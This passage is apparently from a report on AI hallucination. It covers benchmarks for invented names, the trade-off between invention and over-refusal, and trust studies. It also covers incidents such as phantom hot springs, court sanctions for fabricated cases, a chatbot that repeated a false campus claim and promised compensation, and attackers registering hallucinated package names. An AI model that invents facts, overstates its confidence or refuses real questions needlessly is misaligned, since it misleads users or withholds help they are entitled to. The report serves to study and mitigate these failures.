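Two tests in Chinese instead hide the falsehood in the question. One is HalluQA, a 2023 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, which does this in some of its questions. One question asks whether SF Express or Dongfeng Express is faster. SF Express is a real courier, but Dongfeng Express isn't, and the sample wrong answer calls both well-known firms before choosing SF. Of the 24 models tested, only GPT-4 got more than half of the 69 hardest misleading questions right.

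HalluQA's scores don't measure how often models err in everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues wrote many of the questions to defeat particular models. For most of these, they kept a question only if those models failed it at least three times in five. They also counted "I don't know" as a hallucination unless the question had no answer. This stops a model from scoring well by always refusing, but it counts a harmless refusal the same as an invented answer.

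*Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) reports the University of Hong Kong's 2025 test of 37 models. In one question, a user complains about an iPhone used in 2000, seven years before Apple sold any. HKU Business School's example of a bad answer agrees that the phone was poor and recommends an "iPhone 2" from 2001, an "iPhone 3" from 2003 and an "iPhone Nano" from 2005. Another question asks for the line before the opening line of a Tang poem, and the bad answer gives the line after it. Other questions ask for information directly, such as one requesting three references on privacy preferences. One model invented all three.

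In HKU Business School's full table, Claude 4 Opus with extended thinking had the highest factual score, 73 out of 100, and Spark 4.0 Ultra had the lowest, 19. GPT-5 with thinking ranked first overall because the ranking gives as much weight to following instructions and the supplied text, on which it scored 100, as to factual accuracy. The factual score is more relevant to invented names, but it combines three types of question and gives no separate result for false facts.

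Small gaps in the table mean little. Every score for following instructions and text is a multiple of four, which suggests only 25 such questions. If so, one answer moves the overall score by two points, which is the entire gap between first and second place.

### Why the test needs real things too

Gemma models refused to describe any of HalluLens's invented medicines, but they also refuse to give information about real ones. A test with only invented items can't show whether a model recognises a false name or just avoids the subject.

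Suppose a tester asks two models about 100 invented lakes and 100 real ones. Model A declines to answer about 90 of the invented lakes and 30 of the real ones. Model B declines on 70 of the invented lakes and 5 of the real ones. On the invented lakes alone, A does better than B, and a program that declines everything does best. The table scores all three on both sets of lakes, using two different penalties for an error. A needless refusal adds 1 point under both, and a lower total is better.

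| | Model A | Model B | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lakes described as real | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Real lakes declined | 30 | 5 | 100 |
| Total cost if an invention costs 1 | 40 | 35 | 100 |
| Total cost if an invention costs 5 | 80 | 155 | 100 |

B does better than A if the two errors are equally bad. The models tie, with a total of 42.5 each, if an invention is 1.25 times as bad as the other error. If it is five times as bad, A does better, and B falls behind even the program that always declines.

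These totals also depend on half the test questions being about invented lakes, which isn't true of ordinary use. If only 50 of 1,000 questions concern invented lakes, A makes 5 inventions and 285 needless refusals, while B makes 15 inventions and about 48 needless refusals. B then has the lower total penalty even when an invention counts five times as much as a refusal, at about 123 to A's 310. A does better only when an invention counts nearly 24 times as much. A company should therefore estimate how often its users ask about things that don't exist before it chooses a model. The example also assumes that both models describe the real lakes correctly. Wrong answers about real lakes need their own penalty.

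HalluLens includes a separate set of questions about real facts from Wikipedia, so it measures both kinds of error. The first column below averages the results for the two sets of invented names, and the other columns show results for the Wikipedia questions.

| Model | Invented things accepted (%) | Real questions declined (%) | Wrong when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9 | 56.8 | 26.8 |
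| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0 | 52.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 4.1 | 45.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5 | 1.1 | 75.5 |

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o make opposite trade-offs between declining real questions and accepting invented things, much like models A and B. But Claude 3 Sonnet declined as many real questions as Llama 3.1 405B and accepted more than five times as many invented things, so the trade-off isn't fixed. A model can get better at telling real things from invented ones, instead of just becoming more or less cautious.

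The refusal figures overstate the problem for well-known subjects. The Wikipedia questions are about narrow facts, such as how the film *Honeyland* ranked in a critics' survey, and declining is the right response when a model lacks the answer. When Bang and colleagues asked for longer answers about better-known subjects, Llama 3.1 405B declined only 8.9% of the time and GPT-4o 0.1%. A fairer comparison would use the same wording for real and invented things and match them for obscurity.

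### Scores for current models

The models tested in HalluLens are now old. The newest scores come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions are about real facts, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know something, not how often it accepts an invented thing as real. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models answer without search and are told to answer only if they are confident.

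The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so an abstention counts as zero. A separate hallucination rate divides the incorrect answers by all the answers that weren't fully correct, including abstentions. At launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it got about 49% of all the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of just 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

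Scores have since risen a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in the April 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Models that know more have not always hallucinated less. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 then had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. In March, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, Grok 4.20 set a record for not hallucinating but scored well below the leaders on general ability.

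A low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself. In the September edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 44, but MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that answers few questions correctly can still achieve that rate if it declines nearly all the others.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

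The choice between Carbon and Fable 5.1 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, as it did with the lakes. Carbon leads by eight points when a wrong answer loses one point, but Fable 5.1 leads when the penalty is less than about half a point. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its score isn't among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

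Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on published questions. HalluLens guards against this by making up new names for each run, and Artificial Analysis keeps part of its test private. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on the public and private questions, so there is little sign that the models had trained on the public ones.

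Artificial Analysis has also added AA-Omniscience to its general ranking, the Intelligence Index. In November 2025 the index combined ten other tests. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine. Kalai and colleagues had argued that separate hallucination tests would change little while the main leaderboards rewarded guessing, so this is a small step towards what they wanted.

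### Retrieval

Search prevents many invented sources but fewer unsupported claims, as HalluHard showed with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that search cut the model's hallucination rate from about 60 to 30 percent across all of HalluHard's subjects, which include court cases, medical guidelines, programming and research questions. The test is harder than a single question because it continues each conversation for three turns.

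Search seems to help less when a question contains a false premise. Cheng and colleagues found that four chatbots with search avoided hallucination on an average of 75% of ordinary knowledge questions, compared with 27% for 12 chat models without it. On the standard misleading questions, the averages were almost the same, at 63% with search and 61% without. On the hardest misleading questions, they were 38% with search and 26% without. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different models from 2023, rather than the same models with search on and off.

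One likely reason is that web pages rarely mention what doesn't exist. A search for Yanqi Lake finds plenty about the real lake in Huairou, but hardly any page would mention that Fudan has no lake of that name, so the model has to notice that the location in the results conflicts with the question. A developer could help by having the software look up the place in a gazetteer and compare its coordinates with the university's.

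### Having software copy the reference

If a model never writes the authors, title or DOI, it can't invent them. Szeider built a tool on this principle for DBLP, an index of more than six million computer science publications. The model searches the index and chooses a record, but passes only the record's identifier to the software. The software fetches the entry from DBLP and saves it straight to the user's bibliography, changing only the short label the manuscript uses to cite it.

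In Szeider's test with vague descriptions of papers, this tool produced a fully correct reference 82.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as web search. In a third arrangement, the model could search DBLP but had to write out the entry itself, and 47.1% of entries were fully correct. None had false details, but 36.5% lacked something such as a DOI or page numbers. Access to the database was therefore enough to remove the false details, but removing the omissions also required direct copying.

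With direct copying, the model still chose the wrong paper in 15.7% of cases, only slightly less often than with web search. Szeider expects this to improve when the model can ask the user which paper they mean, which the test didn't allow. A wrong choice may be harder to notice, because every detail in the reference is correct and the DOI works.

The test also favoured the tool in two ways. Szeider drew all 104 papers from DBLP, so the index always contained the right answer, which it wouldn't for most books or medical papers. Every description also referred to a real paper. Adding 104 descriptions of papers that don't exist would show whether the model reports finding nothing or picks the nearest match.

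### Training and instructions that allow "I don't know"

Post-training can make models invent less by scoring "I don't know" above a wrong guess, as with the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose. After OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't do a task, the model gave far fewer deceptive answers about missing images, but its errors on obscure facts fell much less.

Ordinary post-training also teaches a model to question false premises, though it sometimes makes the model worse at other tasks. HalluQA tested Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model, before and after chat training. The share of standard misleading questions it answered without hallucinating rose from 23% to 62%, but the share for knowledge questions fell from 46% to 32%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to behave well can weaken its other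 abilities. Some of the drop may come from the model answering "I don't know" more often, which HalluQA would count as hallucination, rather than from lost knowledge.

Developers can also make models decline fewer questions. Llama 3.3 70B declined far fewer of HalluLens's questions about real things than Llama 3.1 70B did, and answered 40% correctly instead of 30%. But it also treated 41% of the invented things as real, up from 24%. The change helped users who asked about real things, and an ordinary accuracy test would have shown that improvement but missed the increase in accepted inventions.

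Changing the instructions is much easier than retraining. A user can add "If you aren't sure that this exists, say so", which makes a refusal an acceptable answer. This is worth trying, but the evidence that it works is weak. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues told every model that abstaining is better than being wrong, and GPT-5 still had an 81% hallucination rate. All but one of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, although none got more than 39% right. The researchers didn't run the test without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough.

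An instruction also can't supply information the model lacks. If the model's internal activity doesn't distinguish a false pairing, such as Yanqi Lake and Fudan, from a true one, telling the model to answer only when confident will either fail to stop the invention or make the model decline true pairings too.

### Repairing an answer after the model writes it

Software can check a finished answer and send it back to the model for correction. This has worked best so far on dead links, which Rao and colleagues nearly eliminated with the urlhealth checker. For claims, Szeider describes Citation-Enhanced Generation, in which software has a model rewrite each unsupported claim until a citation supports it.

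A link checker confirms that a page opens but doesn't check whether the page supports the sentence citing it. If the software deletes a dead link but keeps the sentence, the reader sees a claim with no source and no sign that a link was removed. The software should delete the sentence too, unless the model can find a real source for it.

Replacing a source is riskier than deleting one, because a model that has to cite something may cite a real paper that is on roughly the same subject but doesn't support the claim. This error is harder to notice than an invented source. The software should therefore be able to stop after a few attempts and report that it found no source. Repeated rewriting also uses more computing time, and a repair that relies on a model to judge whether a source supports a claim will repeat that model's mistakes.

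### Refusals about real things

Making a model more cautious mostly affects its answers about obscure subjects. In HalluLens, Llama and Claude models declined more often when a question was based on a less prominent Wikipedia page, while GPT-4o kept answering and made more errors. A cautious model may therefore tell a student that it knows of no lake at Fudan, although Ri Hu is there, or fail to name a little-known researcher's only paper. The student could easily take "I don't know of one" to mean that none exists.

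A more useful reply separates what the model couldn't confirm from what it could. For Yanqi Lake, the reply might include that the model found no lake of that name at Fudan, that the well-known one is in Beijing's Huairou District, and that the university publishes a campus map. This gives the student somewhere to look without inventing anything. A chatbot with search should also search before it declines, since many of the things it can't recall have their own web page.

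Developers can catch excessive caution by running the same mix of real and invented names before and after each change, and reporting how often the model describes invented names and how often it declines real ones. The set needs to be fairly large, because a model that declines 90 of 100 invented lakes could have a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so a change of three or four points may be chance. The real names should include plenty of obscure ponds and little-cited papers, because a model that declines only those would still pass a test whose real names were all famous lakes.

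## What happened to people who relied on invented names

An invented name does harm only when somebody acts on it. Tourists have set out for places that don't exist, and lawyers have cited cases that no court decided. Many of these people could have discovered the error with one search or phone call. Research on how people judge chatbot answers helps explain why they didn't check.

### Why people believe the answer

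Someone who has never heard of a place or a paper can judge it only by the answer that mentions it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge answers this way. They showed 301 participants exam and trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw only the text, while the researchers could also see the probability the model assigned to the answer.

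People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. If the same holds for names, an invented lake described with a construction date and a wooden bridge will convince more people than one with only a name.

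People judged the answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that public models were reluctant to express doubt even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. People in their experiments relied heavily on answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. The researchers also found that the human raters whose judgments developers use in post-training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty, so training on those ratings could teach a model to sound sure. Both studies used models that are now old, but they mostly measured people, who have changed less.

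References also make people trust an answer more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own through a website. Each person saw answers with no citations, one or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got pages the software picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Answers with citations got higher ratings, but five citations did no better than one.

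The detailed results are weaker than the abstract's claim that even random citations increased trust. Answers with random citations scored lower than answers with relevant ones. When people had inspected the random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance.

A much larger experiment found that references increased people's trust in an AI answer and their willingness to share it, and that it made no difference whether the references were valid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine public questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. They randomly chose who saw references, and whether those references were valid or were invented or broken. But when they analysed the questions separately, references clearly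 raised trust on only three of the nine.

The two studies may have had different results for bad references because the references looked different. A random link in the first study could lead to a page on an obviously unrelated subject. An invented reference usually fits its subject, so the second study is probably the better guide to what happens when a chatbot makes up a paper.

Li and Aral also coloured the text to show where the model was more or less certain. This reduced trust even when the colours marked some passages as highly certain. A company that wants people to like its answers therefore has a reason to show references and hide the model's uncertainty.

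### How often people look at the sources

In the study by Ding and colleagues, people checked citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. The study used a generous definition of checking, which was moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. More than half of the participants who had citations never checked one. Those who did check tended to trust the answer less, but the study can't show whether checking reduced their trust or they checked because they already distrusted the answer.

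In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 ordinary exchanges from two collections of conversations that users had shared or agreed to donate, all from 2025 or earlier. In 368,644 of them, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in only 28.7% of those replies, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

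The answers often sounded as if they had sources. Software found phrases that invoked research, reports or experts in 31.9% of them, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software was right about two thirds of the time and the collections may not have kept every link users saw. Correcting for the software's errors alone still leaves about 16 answers with such phrases for every one with a web address.

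These records don't show whether anyone opened a link or searched elsewhere, so 28.7% isn't the share of people who verified an answer. Some who carried on may have checked the answer in another window, while others only asked the same model "Are you sure?"

### Trips to places that don't exist

Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company in Peru, overheard two tourists in a rural town planning to hike alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They showed him a screenshot with a vivid description of it. He told the BBC's Lynn Brown, whose 2025 article also appeared as *AI is sending people to places that don't exist*, that there is no such canyon and that the name combines two places unrelated to the description. According to Mugglehead, the tourists had spent about US$160 to get to a rural road near Mollepata. Their plan was dangerous because they would next have walked into the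 Andes without a guide. The story rests on Gongora Meza's account, and the chatbot is unidentified.

Articles about this case often add that 30% of international travellers use AI to plan trips and that 33% have received false information. Resultsense's *AI Travel Planning Tools Create Dangerous ‘Hallucinations’ for Travellers* (2025) attributes both figures to "a survey", which is hard to trace. The second figure seems to refer to people who used AI, not to all travellers. "False information" could mean a wrong opening time, so the figure doesn't show that a third of them went looking for something that didn't exist.

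More people fell for the invented hot springs at Weldborough, a small town in north-east Tasmania. The Tasmania Tours website listed them in an article called "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026" (We Are Explorers). The article also listed the Hastings thermal springs, which are real (Euronews, 2026). The only water near Weldborough is the Weld River, which is very cold.

People who couldn't find the springs went to the local pub. Its owner, Kristy Probert, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that she was getting about five phone calls a day and at least two or three visitors, according to OutKick's *AI-Generated Travel Blog Sends Tourists Flocking To Hot Springs That Don't Exist*. One group of 24 drivers from the mainland had made a detour. She offered them free beer all night if they found the springs, and they didn't come back.

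The New Daily (2026) wrote of "hundreds" of tourists, but Probert's figures don't quite establish that. She said the problem lasted a couple of months. Two or three arrivals a day for two months would be 120 to 180 people, but she may have been describing the busiest days.

The company's owner, Scott Hennessey, told the ABC that "our AI has messed up completely". CNN's report, carried by RNZ (2026), adds that the company had outsourced its marketing material. The company removed the article. Unlike the hikers in Peru, these visitors may never have used a chatbot. They had read a travel company's recommendation, and few people would think to check that the hot spring it described existed.

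### The chatbot that offered to pay for its mistakes

A Chinese court has ruled on an error much like the lake at Fudan. In June 2025, according to Sixth Tone, a user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. When Liang objected, the system repeated the claim. It then produced a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Soha's story about a chatbot that gave the wrong location for a university's main campus appears to concern the same dispute.

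Liang did sue the developer, but for a smaller sum, 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation. The court dismissed the case in January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

The promise had no legal force because an AI system has no legal status of its own in China. The court reasoned that the system can't intend to make a contract, so its output wasn't a binding offer. The developer also hadn't authorised it to make promises, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

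According to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, the court treated the chatbot's false information as part of a service, not a product. If it had been a product, Liang could have argued that the developer was liable for a defect even if the developer had been careful. Because it was a service, he had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered real harm. Liang couldn't show harm, partly because he had looked up the facts himself and hadn't relied on the answer, by Thorpe's account, which is less authoritative than the others.

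Users who check an answer avoid being misled and so have no loss to claim for, but if they don't check and lose something as a result, the developer can reply that they should have checked. The ruling doesn't settle what would have happened if Liang had paid for a trip to the campus.

Gowling WLG summarises the approach of Chinese courts as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". On that reading, a provider isn't at fault just because an answer is false, but it could be if it fails to tell users about the system's limits. The court also warned that making providers liable for every error could hold back innovation. This was a first-instance judgment about a small sum, and another court may rule differently in a case with a real loss.

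### Lawyers who cited cases that no court decided

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first well-known court case of this kind. Lawyers for a passenger suing the airline filed a document citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin counts ten of these decisions in *AI Hallucination Cases*. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the judge found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and then made false and misleading statements to the court.

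Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill.

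The number doesn't measure how often lawyers cite invented cases. It includes warnings as well as penalties, and misquoted cases as well as invented ones, but it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Readers also send Charlotin examples, so some of the growth may come from people looking harder. Many entries involve people representing themselves, who outnumber lawyers 885 to 587 in the American entries.

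The database also doesn't show which tools are most likely to invent a case. Courts name ChatGPT most often, but Vaquill found that they named a tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Some of the named tools were made for lawyers and search real legal databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of such tools at 17% to 33%. That rate includes answers with wrong or unsupported statements as well as invented cases.

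In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, decided in April 2026, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein of a New York federal court defined the fabricated citations he was punishing narrowly. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case wasn't at the location the lawyer cited and also had nothing to do with her point. He excluded real cases cited with a wrong page number or a wrong name, and real cases on the right topic whose holding she had completely misdescribed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces the passage.

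The lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, never explained where the citations came from. She said she routinely checks case names and citations by hand against legal databases. The judge concluded that she couldn't have done this for these documents, because a manual check would have exposed any of the fabricated citations at once. He ordered her to pay $2,500.

Other lawyers had colleagues or software review their work, but nobody opened the cases. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found made-up quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). At an Illinois firm with roughly 440 lawyers, a partner used ChatGPT for a document that other partners then reviewed. That partner had published an article about the dangers of using AI without verification.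 Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the lead lawyer didn't regard checking the cases as part of his final review.

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* shows how far a court may go if a lawyer keeps citing invented cases. In June 2025 a defence lawyer in this New York trademark case filed a document in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. When the court asked him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and a later filing contained another invented case. He had put the first document through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

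The table shows the range of outcomes, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Case | Date | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Berry v. Early Warning Services* (no lawyer) | April 2026 | Warning | Charlotin |
| Louisiana injury case | May 2026 | $1,000 fine and a three-hour course | The Straits Times |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* | April 2026 | $2,500 | The Volokh Conspiracy |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 | Vaquill |
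| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 per lawyer and six months' suspension from that court | Vaquill |
| Illinois trial court | December 2025 | $50,000 for the firm and $10,000 for the partner | Mondaq |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 | Vaquill |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | February and October 2026 | Default judgment, then $38,877.59 from the lawyer | The National Law Review |

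Most payments are near the lower end of the range, with a median of $3,000 among the 158 American entries that list a dollar amount against a lawyer. What the lawyer did after the discovery often affected the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have faced a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more open.

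People who didn't use a chatbot can lose more than the person who did, as the client in the trademark case did. Invented cases have also reached decisions. Charlotin lists a Quebec case in which a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. He also lists a Georgia case involving both a prosecutor and a judge, in which the state's supreme court threw out a trial court's order and sent the case back. Someone had to notice the invented cases first, and most readers of most documents have less reason to look up each citation than an opposing lawyer does.

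### The Deloitte report in Australia

No opposing lawyer checks the references in a government report. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that didn't exist. One was a book credited to a professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. In October the Associated Press reported that the review also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

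The department replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model from OpenAI. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

That is only partly reassuring. The recommendations may have rested on other evidence, in which case the false references did not affect them. But a reader of the first version could not tell which references mattered, and it took a specialist to recognise that a colleague had never written a plausible-sounding book attributed to them.

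### Software packages that attackers can make real

Most invented names stay unreal after the model writes them. A software package is different, because anyone can create it afterwards.

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by typing a name that their software looks up in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model writes a program that needs a package nobody has published, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But an attacker who learns the invented name can publish harmful code under it, and the next programmer who follows the same suggestion will install that code.

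Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

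If 5.2% of suggested packages were invented and each suggestion were independent, a programmer who accepted 20 packages would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one invented name (1 − 0.948²⁰ ≈ 0.66). Real programs mostly use a few famous packages, so ordinary projects face a lower risk. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

An attacker needs a name that will come up again, so the researchers took prompts that had led to invented packages and reran each one ten times. They found that 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten runs and 39% appeared in none. A name that appears every time is predictable enough to be worth registering, and asking the model again won't reveal that it is invented.

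Looking up the package name isn't enough, because an attacker may have published a real package under it. A programmer also has to check who published it, how long it has been available and whether established projects use it. Companies can reduce the risk by letting their software install packages only from an approved list.

### Who should answer for an invented name

One view is that the responsibility belongs to the user. The developer of a chatbot can't know whether someone asking about a lake is writing a quiz question or planning a coach trip, but the user knows and can decide how much to check. Checking is often easy, and some people needed only one phone call to the Weldborough pub before travelling. The risk is also well known. The Louisiana judge wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". If developers had to pay for every false name, they would also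 have good reason to make models too cautious about real but obscure things.

The case against the provider starts with the experiments on trust. The provider chose a design that puts a warning to be careful at the bottom of the screen, below references and fluent detail that discourage caution. It can also fix some errors with far less effort than its users can. If a chatbot gives a million people an invented link and each needs two minutes to discover the problem, together they spend more than 33,000 hours. A link checker that the company installs once could catch most of those links before anyone sees them, as urlhealth did in tests.

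Willison's blog quotes a fairness argument from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries its employees wrote, Schneier argues, it should also be liable when it has AI write them. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing careful employees with error-prone software.

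Schneier's argument is strongest for a business that publishes AI text as its own, as Tasmania Tours did. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, because the chatbot was part of its website. The chatbot had invented a policy rather than a name, but the same reasoning would apply to a hotel whose chatbot made up a beach.

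The argument is harder to apply to the provider of a general chatbot. Under the Hangzhou ruling, such a provider is liable only if the user proves both fault and harm. In the sanctions cases, the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for checking it, even if the error came from a tool sold for legal research. In all of these rulings except the one from Hangzhou, the person or company that lost had passed false information on to somebody else.

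That seems right for lawyers and consultants, because clients pay them to know whether their sources exist and they have the databases to find out. It is less satisfying for people like the tourists in Peru, who had no professional duty to check and perhaps no good map. None of these rulings decides whether a provider is at fault for leaving out a simple check that would have caught the error. As such checks improve, it will be harder to argue that only the user could have prevented it.

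## Invented references in published research

Many invented references reach print, even though authors, editors and reviewers can all look up a reference before a paper comes out. Five counts published in 2026 give very different totals because they cover different bodies of work and define an invented reference differently. The three that compare years all show a steep rise since 2023.

### How many there are

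*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examines papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Shmatko and colleagues scanned NeurIPS papers for GPTZero, which sells a reference checker. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports on a wider sample that Nature's news team checked with Grounded AI, which also sells reference checking. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit of biomedical papers that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led for The Lancet. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count, which covers PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review.

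| Count | Sample | What counted as invented | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers, 2024 and 2025 | No such work found, or at least two key details wrong | All 2,950 papers that software flagged | 295 papers |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | Fabricated details, including real works blended together | Every reported reference, by GPTZero's staff | 100 references |
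| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 publications from 2025 | No such work at the link, on the web or in the journal's archive | The 100 most suspicious publications | 65 publications |
| The Lancet audit | 97.1 million references, January 2023 to February 2026 | Title in none of four databases | 500 records, to test the software | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references, 2020 to 2025 | Unmatched titles above the rate before chatbots | Many unmatched titles, to see why matching failed | About 146,932 references in 2025 |

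The total from Sakai and colleagues is probably too low, because their software searched only for references that mentioned an ACL conference or the preprint server arXiv, and so ignored most books and journals. Checking the flagged papers by hand was essential, because only one in ten had a confirmed invented reference. The number of affected papers rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025.

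The 100 references GPTZero flagged came from 51 papers according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, or 53 according to Neralla and colleagues. Either way, about 1.1% of the papers were affected. Neralla and colleagues also mention a manual review by Ansari, who classed the vast majority of the 100 as entirely fabricated. This support is useful because GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result, though its scan may have missed other invented references.

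In Nature's sample, 65 of the 100 most suspicious publications had at least one reference that the journalists couldn't trace. Another 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear. If the sample's rate of 65 in 4,000 is typical of the 7 million or so scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 are affected. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be from about 90,000 to 145,000. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the software rated a few hundred other publications as carrying some risk and nobody checked them. The sample also came from five large publishers, which have more money for checking than small ones. Nature's published claim of "tens of thousands" is therefore cautious.

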